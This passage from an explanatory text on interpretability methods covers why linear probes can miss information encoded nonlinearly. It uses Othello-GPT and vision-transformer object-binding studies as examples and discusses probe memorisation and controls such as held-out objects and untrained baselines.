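where 1 means black and −1 means white. If a layer represents $t$ and $m$ along two separate directions, black discs lie at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and white discs at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Each colour occupies two opposite corners of a square, and no straight line separates them.

This also explains why the failed probes were right about three quarters of the time. About 53% of the tiles in the first study were empty. A probe that classified every empty tile correctly and assigned each disc a colour at random would be right about 76% of the time, close to what linear probes achieved in both studies. The low scores for colour could therefore occur even if the network represented the board almost perfectly.

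Testing cross-condition generalisation would have revealed the problem. A probe for disc colour fitted only on black's turns should work well on those turns but mislabel nearly every disc on white's turns. A score far below chance would show that the layer contains the information with its sign reversed.

### Which patches belong to the same object

Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, tested whether a vision transformer's vectors for two patches of a picture show that the patches belong to the same object. For patches with vectors $x$ and $y$, they compared a linear probe with a quadratic one:

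$$\sigma(w\cdot x + w\cdot y + b) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sigma(x^\top W y + b).$$

Here $\sigma$ turns a score into a probability, and the symmetric matrix $W$ lets the probe multiply activities from one patch by activities from the other.

On photographs of everyday scenes, the quadratic probe scored 90.2% on DINOv2-Large, a 2023 member of the DINO family. Always answering "different" would score 72.6%, and a threshold on the distance between the two vectors scored 77.2%. The linear probe did significantly worse, and Li, Salehi and colleagues took this to mean that the network represents the relation in a quadratic form.

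But this linear probe would fail on any layer because its score is a sum of separate terms, one for each patch. A truth probe fails on averaged word vectors for the same reason. If all the patches of an object contribute the same amount, a mixed pair scores halfway between a pair from one object and a pair from the other, so the probe cannot call only the mixed pair "different". It can still do slightly better than guessing, for example by learning that patches of sky usually belong together. The comparison therefore shows what the question requires, but not how the network represents objects.

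The information in each patch may be linear, because a quadratic probe of this kind can apply a linear map to each patch and then compare the results by multiplying them. In a test picture with four identical red cars, the researchers subtracted one car's patches from the matching patches of the others. The results formed groups that flat boundaries could separate.

The table gives the best accuracy of the quadratic probe on models with different kinds of pretraining.

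| Model | Accuracy | Gain over always answering "different" |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-Large | 90.2% | 17.6 points |
| Classifier trained on labelled photographs | 84.2% | 11.6 points |
| CLIP | 82.9% | 10.3 points |
| MAE, trained to fill in missing patches | 76.3% | 3.7 points |

All four networks are large vision transformers and were tested on the same patches, so the probe's flexibility alone cannot explain the 90.2%. In DINOv2, the ability to tell identical objects apart was strongest in the middle layers and weakened in later layers, where patches of different red cars began to count as the same object.

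### Absent, or present in another form

A failed linear probe can mean that a layer doesn't encode a property or that it encodes the property in a form the probe missed. The Othello and patch experiments support the second explanation, but researchers re-examined those failures because they had reasons to expect the information to be there. Othello-GPT played legal moves almost without error, which would be difficult without tracking the board. When there is no such reason, the simpler explanation is often that the layer doesn't encode the property.

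Before concluding that a network lacks some information, we should check whether a linear probe could express the answer at all. It often can't if the question concerns a relation between two objects. We should also check whether the network might use a different description, such as one relative to the current player. We can then use a stronger probe to look for forms we haven't thought of. If that fails too, the information is more likely to be absent, but we can't be certain. MAE's low score, for example, could still be due to a more complicated code or one that the probe had too little data to find.

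The form of the information also affects how the network can use it. A later layer can use a linearly separable property directly, but it needs an extra nonlinear step to use a product of two properties. This step may be easy in a transformer, because attention already compares patches by multiplying their vectors.

### Stronger probes and novel objects

A stronger probe can memorize more labels. A quadratic probe is a linear probe applied to the activities together with all their squares and products, so Cover's count still applies, with many more dimensions. To fit every possible labelling of ninety objects in general position, a linear probe needs a layer of 89 units, while a quadratic probe needs only 12, which give 78 squares and products, 12 activities and a constant. For the same reason, stronger probes tend to have lower selectivity.

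MASC can also memorise, even though it isn't trained by adjusting weights to reduce errors. In a test much like Hewitt and Liang's control task, Ketha and Ramaswamy gave MASC corrupted labels but applied it to networks trained only on correct ones. On AlexNet with CIFAR-100, MASC fitted the corrupted labels with high accuracy, so the probe itself must have memorised them. AlexNet had only 500 training images per class and layers with up to 4,096 units, so each class's directions could capture nearly all of its images. MASC memorised far less with handwritten digits, where each class had about 6,000 images.

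Testing on novel objects helps because stored answers don't apply to them. A quadratic probe on the two codes from the constructed example shows this. In code B, multiplying the unit for centre pattern 3 by the unit for side pattern 5 gives 1 for object $(3,5)$ and 0 for every other object. Such products give the probe the joined code, with one unit per object. The probe can then fit any labels for the ninety trained objects, but when trained on the right labels it still classifies the ten withheld objects correctly. In code A, only one unit is active at a time, so every product of two different units is zero and the probe's predictions for withheld objects are still guesses. Accuracy on withheld objects therefore distinguishes the codes with a quadratic probe as well as with a linear one.

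Comparing trained and untrained networks can check for "decoding from the retina", in which a strong probe computes the property itself. Testing on novel objects does not control for this risk. In the Othello study, adding a hidden layer to the probe reduced its best error from 20.4% to 1.7% on the trained network, but only from 26.7% to 25.4% on an untrained one. The stronger probe could not work out the board from the moves alone, so it must have used something the trained network had learned. That knowledge also extended to unfamiliar games. When Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained another version without any game that began with one of the four possible opening moves, only 0.02% of its predictions on the full range of games were illegal.
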